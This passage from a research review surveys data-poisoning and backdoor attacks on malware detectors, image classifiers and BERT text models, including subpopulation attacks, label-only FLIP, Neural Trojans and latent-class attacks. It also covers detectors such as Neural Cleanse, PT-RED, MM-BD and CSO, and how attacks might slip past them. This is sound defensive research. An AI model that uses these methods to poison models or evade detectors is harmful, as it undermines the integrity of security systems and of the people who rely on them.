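Most other work uses triggers. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Berend and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a detector miss any malware with an implanted trigger but still catch other malware. Detection of malware with the trigger fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison. This shows that poisoning can make a detector miss all malware that carries a trigger, but not that it can do the same for a malware family without one. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) also uses triggers, which it places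 in harmless programs with correct labels.

Attackers leave the labels correct because they usually can't change them. *RAMP* (2026), another paper on malware backdoors, acknowledges that flipping labels is typically easier for attackers who can do it. But antivirus companies usually train their detectors in-house, as *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) points out, and outsiders have little or no control over the labels. Outsiders can, however, supply programs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes how companies acquire large numbers of programs from outside platforms, which gather files from many sources and label them with the verdicts of several antivirus products. An attacker can release a file expecting it to end up in somebody's training set.

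A new malware family could therefore be mislabelled as benign even if the attacker has no access to the labels. If the antivirus products don't recognise it, they will label it benign, and the platform will pass on that label. This is an inference, because *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* uses the platforms only to spread harmless programs that contain a trigger.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses an experimental design that comes close to a latent class attack. Malware modified to evade detection is added to a new detector's training data. A separate classifier stands in for the source of the labels, and a fraction of the malware, τ, evades it and is labeled benign. With τ = 0, every label is correct and the new detector trains on more difficult cases. With τ = 1, all the added malware is labeled benign. The design involves false labels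 and no trigger, as in a latent class attack, but the programs don't have to belong to a single new family.

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. *MOTIF* (2021), a public dataset whose family labels come from expert reports, contains 3,095 malicious programs from 454 families. It was the largest public dataset of its kind at the time, yet it averages fewer than seven programs per family. The paper attributes the unusual errors in malware labels to the large number of families that analysts may not know about yet. A detector could learn a new family under the wrong label because of ordinary labeling mistakes, and a search for latent classes would then flag that family even though nobody had attacked the model.

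If a detector wrongly labels a malicious program benign, the program can run on every computer that uses the detector until somebody notices the damage. To reduce this risk, a company could hold back new files for a few weeks and collect antivirus verdicts again before training on them, since some products may have recognised the malware family by then. It could also run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Many detectors, including those in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, judge a file without running it, so a program they have learned to accept may still be detected when it starts to encrypt files or send out passwords.

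## Other attacks that need no trigger or only false labels

Most of the attacks on door cameras and malware detectors described so far use a trigger. Several other attacks need no trigger or plant one using only false labels. A few of them are similar enough to the latent class attack to raise doubts about how new it is. These attacks differ in which examples get the false label, whether the affected inputs belong to a known class, and whether the attacker has to add anything to an input once the model is in use.

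### Subpopulation attacks

A subpopulation attack makes a classifier fail on one group of inputs while its other answers stay roughly the same. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues define such a group as inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance, such as green cars in CIFAR-10 or older men in a face dataset. These are ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to alter them once the model is in use.

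The attacker doesn't know the finished model's weights or the exact training examples. He can add examples but can't change existing ones, and he has a separate dataset of the same kind as the developer's.

If the attacker's examples carry annotations besides the label, such as the age and race of each person in photographs for classifying gender, he can pick a combination, for instance white people between 30 and 45. Jagielski and colleagues call this FeatureMatch. Without annotations, he can use a network to find the groups, which they call ClusterMatch. He trains his own network on his dataset, runs every image through it and takes the feature vectors from one layer. He then compresses each vector to ten numbers and sorts the images into 100 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

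Once he has a group, the attacker adds false labels. He takes members of the group from his own dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The poisoning rate α is relative to the size of the group, so at α = 1 the group has as many false labels as true ones. Jagielski and colleagues measure the result on new test images from the group:

target damage = poisoned model's error rate on the group − clean model's error rate on the group.

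The subtraction removes the errors that a clean model would have made anyway, which the success rates in the latent class experiments still include.

For the main test on CIFAR-10, they gave 25,000 training images to the developer and the other 25,000 to the attacker. The victim was a VGG-16 network pretrained on a much larger image collection and then trained further on the developer's half. The table gives the target damage in percentage points.

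| Clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cluster | 42.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| Average of the worst five | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Average of the worst ten | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues highlight an attack that added only 126 images and produced an error rate of 74% on one subpopulation. This seems to be the 73.8 in the table, which is an increase in error, so the error rate itself was probably a little higher. The 126 images are 0.5% of the training set and, if the classes were about equal in size, 5% of the images labelled as the target class, compared with half in the latent class experiments. Accuracy on images outside the cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points in the five most damaging attacks at α = 1.

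The 74% is the worst result among 100 clusters, though, and a cluster has only about 100 test images. The attack also worked much better when the attacker knew what type of network the developer used. When Jagielski and colleagues built the clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, the damage to the worst cluster was only about 16 points.

The victims of a subpopulation attack belong to known classes, so the training data still contains correctly labelled members of the group, and the false labels have to outweigh them. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with an idealised learner that gives every member of a group the most common label in that group. The attacker has to falsify more than half of the group's labels to defeat this learner. A latent class has no correct labels, so a single false one would be enough.

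Real networks don't behave so simply. Gupta and colleagues also ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups defined by annotation. Even at high poisoning rates, the attacks did little damage in the smallest groups, averaging 4 points for internet comments and 9 points for photographs of celebrities. The models apparently didn't extend the false label to the whole group. A latent class attack with very few images might fail for the same reason, although a class from outside the task probably stands out more than young men with blond hair and beards, who look much like other young men.

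The damage also depended on the size of the network. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, it was 2 points in BERT Tiny, a very small language model, and 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. The pattern was weaker for photographs. At α = 1, the largest image network was damaged no more on average than the smallest. These results are only weak evidence that bigger image classifiers would learn a latent class from fewer examples.

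Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied what makes some groups easier to poison than others. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, they looked for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would make the model misclassify half of a group. One strong predictor was the difference in loss on the clean training data between the clean model and a model that gets the group wrong. If the second model's loss is only slightly higher, the attack needs few poisoned examples.

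By this measure, a latent class seems a very easy target, because a flexible enough network can give the class any label without raising its loss on the clean data. Rose and colleagues didn't test a latent class, and their results for linear classifiers may not carry over to deep networks.

### Semantic and label-only backdoors

A semantic backdoor relies on a property that some inputs already have. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of labelling green cars as frogs in the training set. Green cars are rare, so the model's accuracy hardly changes. This seems no different from a subpopulation attack that selects its group by colour. Jagielski and colleagues relate FeatureMatch to an earlier attack on green cars, which its inventors tested only on particular images and not on new green cars.

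Yang and colleagues distinguish their own attack from semantic backdoors on the grounds that a semantic backdoor still needs a trigger, or something like one, at test time. Sun and colleagues, however, say the attacker doesn't have to modify the input either during training or afterwards. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. If someone paints his car green to get it past a camera, the paint is a trigger, but a car that left the factory green gets the same label without being modified. The clearer difference between the two attacks is that a green car still belongs to a known class, cars.

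Sun and colleagues also built a detector called SODA, which analyses how a trained network's neurons contribute to its predictions, then adjusts the ones responsible for the backdoor. They tested it on 21 networks trained on six datasets and report that it found and removed semantic backdoors, and that existing detectors were ineffective against them. So researchers were already looking inside networks for attacks without an artificial trigger before Yang and colleagues proposed LC-CSO.

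In a label-only backdoor attack, the attacker changes training labels but not images, though the backdoor still has a trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) consider developers who pay crowdsourced workers to label their images. In their method, FLIP, the attacker first trains his own network on data with an ordinary backdoor, saving copies of the network during training. He then looks for labels that would make a network trained on clean images change in the same way.

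Take a saved copy with weights θₖ. One training step on the backdoored data changes the weights to θₖ₊₁, while one step on clean images with adjusted labels changes them to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two results, relative to the size of the backdoored step. The adjusted labels are blends of several classes. In the last step, he picks the images whose blend leans most strongly towards a wrong class and labels them as that class.

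A ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 false labels out of 50,000 assigned 99.4% of trucks with a faint wave pattern to the target class. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack's success depended heavily on the model and the trigger. With the same number of false labels, the success rate was 81.2% for a ResNet-18, and only 21.2% for the ResNet-32 when the trigger was three altered pixels instead of the wave.

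FLIP leaves a much less regular pattern in the data than a latent class attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) explains that the relabelled images don't have to come from one class or share one new label. They all belong to known classes, and someone still has to add the wave pattern to an image of a truck when the model is in use.

Jha and colleagues say that an attack without a trigger is easy to carry out with false labels alone, citing a 2010 paper among other earlier work. Their crowdsourcing scenario also suggests that a latent class attack could be done without adding any images. If the developer's collection already includes photographs of the outsider, a dishonest labeller only has to label them as Ben.

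### Inputs from outside the task

The closest predecessor of the latent class attack is almost nine years older. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagine a company that buys a trained face recognition network for its access control system. The seller has trained the network to recognise a spy as somebody with legitimate access, so the system lets him in. Liu and colleagues call the spy's photograph a trigger, but they mean the whole image, not a pattern added to it. Like Yang and colleagues, they point out that the buyer's tests won't reveal the spy.

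Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on digits instead of faces. They combined the 60,000 handwritten training digits of MNIST with 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. They trained ten small networks and gave the printed 4s a different label in each, from 0 to 9. On average, the networks assigned 99.2% of the printed 4s in the test set to the chosen label. Their accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a clean network.

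The poisoning rate was 1.4%. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so roughly one in eight images with the target label was a printed 4. This is some evidence that the poisoned images in a latent class attack don't have to make up half of the target class, as they did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But printed 4s vary far less than photographs of cats, so a network probably needs fewer examples to learn them.

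A printed 4 is also a poor stand-in for an undeclared class, because 4 is one of the ten known digits. In one of the ten networks, the label was correct. In the other nine, thousands of correctly labelled handwritten 4s could have made the false label harder to learn, yet these networks must have averaged at least 99.1%, since the average over all ten was 99.2%. The experiment lies somewhere between a subpopulation attack and a latent class attack, whereas the spy is a clear example of a latent class.

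The attacker in *Neural Trojans* is the seller, who controls the whole training process. As Liu and colleagues describe the experiment, though, the seller only adds mislabelled images to the training data, which anybody with access to the files could do. Their defences screen the inputs, alter them before they reach the network, or retrain the network on clean data. None of these defences detects tampering by examining the network alone.

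Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, also try to make unknown inputs pass as members of known classes. They attack classifiers that have an extra check for rejecting unknown inputs, for example when the top softmax probability is too low. They assume that the attacker has no real examples of unknown inputs, so he distorts images from the known classes, adds a trigger and trains the model to accept the result. He later adds the trigger to an unknown input to get it accepted. The attack also includes a trigger that makes known inputs look unknown.

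On a collection of public figures' faces, the check separated known people from unknown ones with a ROC AUC of 0.979. When Taghavi and Mirzaei added the triggers to the test images, the AUC fell to 0.027, so the check ranked almost every pair of known and unknown faces in the wrong order. A latent class attacker has real photographs of the outsider and so doesn't need a trigger.

Open-set label noise, such as a leopard labeled as a cat, can accidentally produce the same training data as an attack, and no inspection of the trained network could reveal whether the mislabeling was deliberate. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues, who search training data for classes that are hidden because people mistook their members for something known.

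### How much of the idea is new

| Attack | Examples with the false label | Do the affected inputs belong to a known class? | Must the attacker add anything to an input in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class attack | Images of one undeclared class | No | No |
| Subpopulation attack | Members of one group within the known classes | Yes | No |
| Semantic backdoor | Members of a known class with a rare property | Yes | No, if they already have the property |
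| Label-only backdoor | Selected images from the known classes | Yes | Yes, a trigger |
| Neural Trojan | Inputs from outside the expected data | No for the spy, arguably yes for a printed 4 | No |
| Backdoor against outlier detection | Distorted known-class images with a trigger, as stand-ins for outside inputs | No for the inputs it lets in | Yes, a trigger |
| Accidental open-set noise | Outside images that somebody mistook for a known class | No | There is no attacker |

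Yang and colleagues present the latent class attack as new because it needs no trigger and brings an unknown class into the task. Subpopulation attacks already worked without a trigger, and so did semantic backdoors as Sun and colleagues describe them. Neither brings in an unknown class, but *Neural Trojans* does, with a spy who is an outsider and whose unaltered face gets a false label. In 2017, Chen and colleagues also got a network to accept an outsider's photograph as a listed person, although the network only had to recognise noisy copies of that photograph.

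The latent class paper cites Sun and colleagues and Jha and colleagues among its 15 references, but none of the papers by Chen, Jagielski or Liu and their colleagues. Omitting *Neural Trojans* matters even in a short paper, because it describes the same threat to the same kind of system. The basic idea of the attack was therefore not new in 2026.

Liu and colleagues tried only one kind of outside input, and it resembled a known digit. Yang and colleagues later tested the idea much more thoroughly, with many different classes of photographs.

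The search for a latent class after training, without the training data, has the stronger claim to novelty. Liu and colleagues screened inputs or retrained the network, and Zhao and colleagues needed the training data. SODA examines the network, but for a backdoor that affects members of known classes. None of them searched for a whole undeclared class using only the model. Somebody else may have done so under another name, and that work would be easy to miss because papers use terms differently. For example, "trigger" means a pattern of pixels in one paper and a photograph of a spy in another.

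## How the latent class is represented inside the trained network

Searching the model alone can reveal a latent class only if the attack has left a recognisable trace in the network. Training never rewards the poisoned door camera for distinguishing the outsider from Ben, so the network might compute different feature vectors for them or the same one for both.

### Separate clusters or a single one

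Suppose a feature vector has only four numbers. To get each employee's score, the head multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, as the last layer of an image classifier usually does. Photographs of Ana give vectors close to (10, 0, 0, 0), those of Ben (0, 10, 0, 0) and those of Chloe (0, 0, 10, 0).

If the network keeps the outsider separate, his photographs might give (0, 0, 0, 10). The head can then label both men as Ben with the weights (0, 1, 0, 1) for Ben's score. Each man scores 10, although their vectors are at right angles. The fourth weight doesn't affect the scores for photographs of Ana, Ben or Chloe, so a defender who has only photographs of the staff can't explain why it is there. An input that scores highly for Ben through the fourth number alone would expose the attack.

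If the network merges the two men, the outsider's photographs give the same vector as Ben's, (0, 10, 0, 0). Ben's weights can then be (0, 1, 0, 0), as in an unpoisoned camera. The feature extractor must have learned to turn the outsider's face into Ben's vector, but the features contain no extra direction for a defender to look for.

Two clusters can also be separate without helping the defender. If we add a fifth number that is 0 for Ben and 5 for the outsider, and the head gives it no weight, the outsider's vector becomes (0, 10, 0, 0, 5). This is easy to distinguish from Ben's vector, but the head labels the outsider as Ben because their second numbers are the same. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a paper on a model that recognises species, describes a similar arrangement, in which differences in appearance within a species lie at right angles to the differences between species. But that model learned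 by matching images to the text of species names, so it isn't an ordinary classifier.

### Neural collapse

Developers often keep training a network after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the softmax probability of the correct label approaches 100%. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied how the last layer's feature vectors change during this period. They trained 480 models on seven image datasets, using three types of network and 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data).

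Within each class, the vectors of the training images moved closer to their average, the class mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible. Once the overall mean was subtracted, the cosine similarity between any two class means approached −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For nine classes, this is −0.125. The head's weights for each class also came to point in the same direction as that class's mean. Papyan and his colleagues called this pattern neural collapse.

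The door camera example suggests why it might happen. With the weights (0, 1, 0, 1), a vector of length 10 scores 10 for Ben if it is (0, 10, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 10), but 14.1 if it is (0, 7.07, 0, 7.07). Training that keeps raising Ben's score would push both men's vectors towards the last of these. The fourth number would then no longer distinguish the outsider's photographs from Ben's, because it would be large for both.

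Many mathematical explanations of neural collapse assume that training can set each feature vector freely, regardless of the image, so the result depends only on the labels. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the images into account for a three-layer network trained on squared error, and showed that training still leads to solutions in which the variation within each class vanishes.

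Complete collapse would merge the network's representations of the outsider and Ben, at least for their training photographs, because both sets have the same label. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse happens gradually, starting before the network has fitted all its training data and continuing long afterwards. Training may have stopped at any point in this process for a network that a developer uses.

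### Experiments with merged labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how far a network still distinguishes two classes that share a label. (This Yang is not the one who named the latent class attack.) They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels.

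By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes in each cluster still formed separate groups. Even after the training error had reached zero, images from the same original class were closer together on average than images from different original classes with the same label. The groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu next tried to recover the ten classes from the features without using the original labels. They used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, to reduce each feature vector to two numbers, then used k-means to split each of the five clusters in two. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups and matched the groups to class names using the assignment that gave the best score. The classifier labelled over 93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18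 trained with all ten labels.

This is close to the design of the latent class experiment on CIFAR-10, but four of the five pairs in that experiment combined an animal with a vehicle. Cat and dog had different labels, as did automobile and truck, so the experiment did not include the pairs that would be easiest for a network to merge.

The recovery rate can also be high when the two groups point in nearly the same direction. Suppose further training has moved Ben to (0, 7.5, 0, 6.6) and the outsider to (0, 6.6, 0, 7.5), and that the photographs of each man vary by only 0.1 in each number. Clustering would separate the men perfectly, yet the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0.99, so a defender looking for a direction unlike any employee's would find almost nothing. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu describe what survives as a "small amount of remaining variation", which may be closer to this example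 than to clusters at right angles.

Networks trained on coarse labels still preserve some finer detail. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. It trained a network with ten outputs, using an auxiliary loss and a loss that compared the summed outputs for each group with the two labels. On average, the network assigned 67.7% of the training images to the right original class, compared with 20% for guessing within the right group.

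In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) relabelled the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with between 2 and 64 broad classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's judgments of which objects are similar better than a network trained on all 1,000 categories did. The judgments covered 1,854 kinds of object, so these networks probably hadn't reduced each class to a single point. However, they used whichever layer best matched people's judgments, and this may not have been the last one.

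### Evidence that classes merge

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found that much less detail survived. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only the labels of its 20 official superclasses, each of which combines five related classes. They used a supervised contrastive loss, which directly pulls together the feature vectors of images with the same label.

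They then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the original 100 classes from the features of test images. Its accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 superclasses did not drop. They report a subclass accuracy of 26.11% for this loss. If the features perfectly identified the superclass but held no other information about the class, the classifier could reach 20%.

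Xue and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model and found that several solutions minimise the training loss equally well. Some of these solutions keep the subclasses apart on new data, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Xue and colleagues suspect that training favours such simple solutions and therefore gradually discards what the network learned about the subclasses.

The low figure might come from the contrastive loss, the similarity of the merged classes, or both. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu provide some evidence on similarity, because they also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses in their usual way. In plots of the features, crabs and lobsters were mixed together, as were bicycles and motorcycles, though these two were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes were much easier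 to tell apart. They judged this from the plots and did not report recovery rates.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also merged related classes. They divided eight of the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, trained a ResNet-18 on these two labels, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy further to recognise the eight original classes. The more collapsed a copy's features were, the lower its eventual accuracy. The further training changed the whole network, so the test only indirectly measures what the features contained.

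The type of network also matters. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found the original classes inside the merged ones in ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG. Yet Hui and colleagues report that VGG's features don't collapse completely on CIFAR-10, even for training images. If both results hold under the same training conditions, the features of a merged class can vary considerably without forming separate clusters for its original classes.

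### What to expect in an attacked model

Yang, Miller and Kesidis expect an attacked model to contain "residual" feature directions, which belong to the latent class and produce the target label with high confidence. They don't report how far apart the latent and target features were in any of their attacked models, so applying the results on merged labels to their attack is an inference.

The available test images could have been used to check whether an attack from cat to dog makes the network represent the two classes similarly. This would involve averaging the feature vectors of the 1,000 cat images and the 1,000 dog images separately, then calculating the cosine similarity of the two averages. The same figure would be needed for a clean model trained without cats, because cats and dogs may have similar features even without an attack.

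Longer training should bring the latent class closer to the target class, which would weaken the extra direction, but the results vary. With dissimilar pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the groups were still distinct after 1,000 epochs. With related classes and a contrastive loss, the distinction peaked at about 200 epochs and then mostly disappeared. Yang, Miller and Kesidis don't say how long they trained, so it's unclear how far their models had collapsed.

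Neural collapse is also weaker on new images than on training images, and weaker in earlier layers than in the last one. Hui and colleagues found clear collapse on training images but not on test images, so the features of new photographs of the outsider would vary more than those of the photographs used for training. In a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, they found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites later work that also found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. A detector that reads an earlier layer might therefore find a better separated latent class. LC-CSO reads the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet comes just before the features used in most of these studies, so it probably benefits little from the weaker collapse in earlier layers.

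Merging should also be more likely when the latent class resembles the target. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) uses a mathematical model in which all images of a class share a common feature and each subclass also has its own. If cats and dogs share enough features that distinguish them from the other eight classes, the network can label both as dogs without learning anything specific to cats. Cats and automobiles share far fewer features, so a network trained to label cats as automobiles probably has to learn separate features for cats.

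The resemblance can exist before anyone poisons the model, as with the cats that clean models labelled as dogs. In an MNIST example from *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023), a model with neither 7 nor 3 among its labels consistently classified 7s as 2s but spread 3s fairly evenly over several digits. Attacks may therefore be hardest to detect when the outsider looks most like Ben, although poisoning also changes the fewest answers in those cases.

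The effect of a smaller dose is harder to predict. Let p be the share of images with the target label that belong to the latent class, and suppose the latent and target images form two tight clusters a distance d apart. The average squared distance of all these images from their common mean is then

p(1 − p)d².

At the dose used in the experiments, p is 1/2 and the result is 0.25d². With 50 latent images and 5,000 genuine ones, p is about 0.0099 and the result is about 0.0098d², roughly 25 times smaller. The target class could therefore look almost fully collapsed on average while the latent images remained far from the genuine ones. Fifty images also contribute little to the total loss, so there is less pressure during training to pull them toward the genuine ones.

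If the network memorised a small latent class one image at a time, there would be no common direction for a detector to find. Small groups are easy to overlook even with access to the data. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) searched for hidden subclasses by clustering the features within each label, but standard methods such as k-means missed small clusters. Dividing the data into more clusters than seemed necessary helped.

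## Detectors built for backdoor triggers, and how orthogonalization improves them

Most methods that inspect a trained network for poisoning search for a trigger, and LC-CSO developed out of these methods. Yang and colleagues compared it with two trigger detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which both did poorly on latent class attacks.

Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and PT-RED share a basic plan. The defender supposes that a class is the target of a backdoor and searches for an input, or a change to an input, that would exploit it. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the input in small steps and keeps the network's weights fixed. It produces a number for each class or pair of classes, and the defender checks whether any of them is far from the rest.

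### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch

If a backdoor makes the door camera label anyone with a certain sticker as Ben, the sticker should work on photographs of Ana and photographs of Chloe. Without a backdoor, a patch would have to cover much of their faces to have the same effect.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for the smallest such patch. They describe it with a pattern Δ, which is a picture the size of the image, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. The patched image is

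x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. For each possible target t, the program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is low when the network assigns the patched images to t, and |m|, the sum of the mask's entries, is low when the patch is small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that over 99% of the images still end up in t.

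The next step is to decide whether any class's mask is suspiciously small. Suppose a camera that recognizes five employees gives mask sizes of 12, 80, 90, 95 and 110. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 78, 10, 0, 5 and 20. Wang and colleagues take the median of these distances, which is 10, and multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They then divide each distance by the result, so the mask of size 12 gets an anomaly index of 78/14.826, or about 5.3. They flag any unusually small mask with an index above 2.

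In their tests, all six networks with a backdoor had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. However, in the four networks they poisoned themselves, poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. In a classifier of 1,283 faces, the method found the right target but also flagged 23 other names.

This search is unlikely to detect a latent class. To make a photograph of Ana look like the outsider, a patch would have to replace most of her face, and a patch of that size showing Ben's face would work even in a clean camera. So Ben's mask should be about as large as anyone else's. There could be exceptions. For example, if the outsider were the only person in the data with an eyepatch, the network might learn to treat the eyepatch as a sign of Ben, and a small patch would be enough.

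Wang and colleagues did not intend to cover this kind of attack, which they class as a variant of ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor. Their example is an image of Obama's face labelled as Bill Gates.

### PT-RED: the smallest added change

A trigger can also be a change too faint for people to see, spread over the whole image. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) searches for such triggers with the method now called PT-RED. One trigger in the paper is a chessboard pattern that changes pixel values by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

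A backdoor may affect only one class, called the source class, so PT-RED examines every ordered pair of a source s and a target t. For each pair, it ideally finds the smallest change v that, when added to the clean images of s, makes the network assign at least a share π of them to t. Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8. In practice, the program starts with no change, adjusts v step by step to raise the probability of t, and stops once the share reaches 80%.

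With ten classes there are 90 pairs. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each change's size, so that the smallest changes give the largest numbers. A backdoor with a single target can involve at most nine pairs, so they use the 81 smallest reciprocals to estimate how the numbers are distributed when there is no attack. If G(r) is the probability that an unattacked pair has a reciprocal of at most r, the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one, r_max, is

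p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰.

They report an attack if p is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for the number of pairs. If an unattacked pair had a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding r_max, p would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, which is too high to report an attack.

Xiang and colleagues tested PT-RED on groups of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the chessboard trigger had a single source class, PT-RED detected 92% of the attacks, while Neural Cleanse detected 16% with its default setting. When all nine other classes were sources, both methods detected every attack. Neural Cleanse needs one patch that works on every other class, so it is poorly suited to a trigger that affects only one class.

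PT-RED's premise doesn't fit a latent class much better. Making photographs of Ana resemble the outsider should take about as large a change as making them resemble Ben. The method might work when the latent class resembles a known class other than the target. If an attacker has labelled cats as ships, making a photograph of a dog look like a cat is enough to get it classified as a ship, so the change required for this pair of classes could be unusually small.

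Even then, the pair might not stand out, because naturally similar classes such as automobiles and trucks may also need only small changes. Xiang and colleagues propose increasing the measured size of the change for pairs that the network already confuses. This correction should prevent some false alarms, but it could also hide an attack that makes the network mistake a few dogs for ships. Yang and colleagues report no results for PT-RED on latent class attacks.

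*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) divides triggers into visible objects, such as a tennis ball beside a chihuahua, and changes too faint to see. It proposes a detector for visible objects and argues that this detector and one for faint changes together cover all evasive backdoors. The outsider's photograph contains neither kind of trigger.

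### MM-BD: the largest margin

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED both assume a particular way of putting the trigger into an image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid this assumption by searching for a whole input. (This Wang is not the one who led the work on Neural Cleanse.) For each class c, they look for the input x with the largest margin,

g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among the other classes k,

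where g_c(x) is the logit for class c. If the logits are 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, the margin is 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben.

The program starts with random noise, so the defender needs no photographs, and adjusts the noise to increase the margin. The result depends on the starting point, so Wang and colleagues ran the search from 30 starting points and kept the largest margin for each class. A test similar to PT-RED's then checks whether the class with the largest margin is an outlier.

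Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor to enlarge the target class's margin because all the poisoned images contain the same trigger. The network overfits to this repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others. Genuine images of a class vary more. Birds, for example, come in many species and appear at different angles.

They also give an argument for a linear model, in which the logit for class c is w_c · x, a weighted sum of the input's entries with weights w_c. Suppose that training makes every example's labelled class win by a margin of at least τ. An unaltered photograph x from source class s must satisfy

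w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ.

With the trigger v added, the same photograph carries the label t, so

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger must erase the source class's lead in score and put the target class ahead. If ordinary photographs of Ana score 2 points higher for Ana than for Ben, and photographs of her with the trigger score 2 points higher for Ben than for Ana, the trigger has shifted the gap by 4 points.

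The outsider's photographs don't have to overcome a correct label in this way. For a photograph u of the outsider, training requires only

w_t · u − w_s · u ≥ τ,

the same as for a genuine photograph of Ben. The outsider's photographs also vary in pose and light, as Ben's do, so the network has no fixed pattern to overfit to. Both reasons for expecting an unusually large margin therefore disappear.

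MM-BD might still detect some latent class attacks because they can leave the training set imbalanced. Wang and colleagues warn that severe imbalance can produce the same kind of overfitting in a clean model. In the latent class experiments, the target label had twice as many images as any other label, which might have enlarged its margin somewhat. An attacker could avoid this imbalance by using fewer images.

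### The linear argument for orthogonalization

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) modifies existing detectors to make them more sensitive. Yang and colleagues released their CSO paper in December 2025, and it is listed for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They had noticed that detectors often miss backdoors for two reasons. If only a few images are poisoned, the trigger may influence the network too little to stand out. A clean class may also have such distinctive features that its score matches or exceeds the target class's.

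Both problems arise because a detector's score for a class depends on both the class's intrinsic features, by which the network recognises genuine members, and any backdoor trigger that targets the class. CSO suppresses the intrinsic features during the search. Since a clean class's score depends only on those features, this should lower it much more than the score of a backdoor's target class.

Yang and colleagues first explain this for a linear classifier. They assume that the weight vector of a clean class is a sum of its own training examples, each multiplied by a non-negative number, so it lies in the span of those examples (the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them). The target's weights also include a share of a poisoned example b, which lies outside the span of the target's genuine examples.

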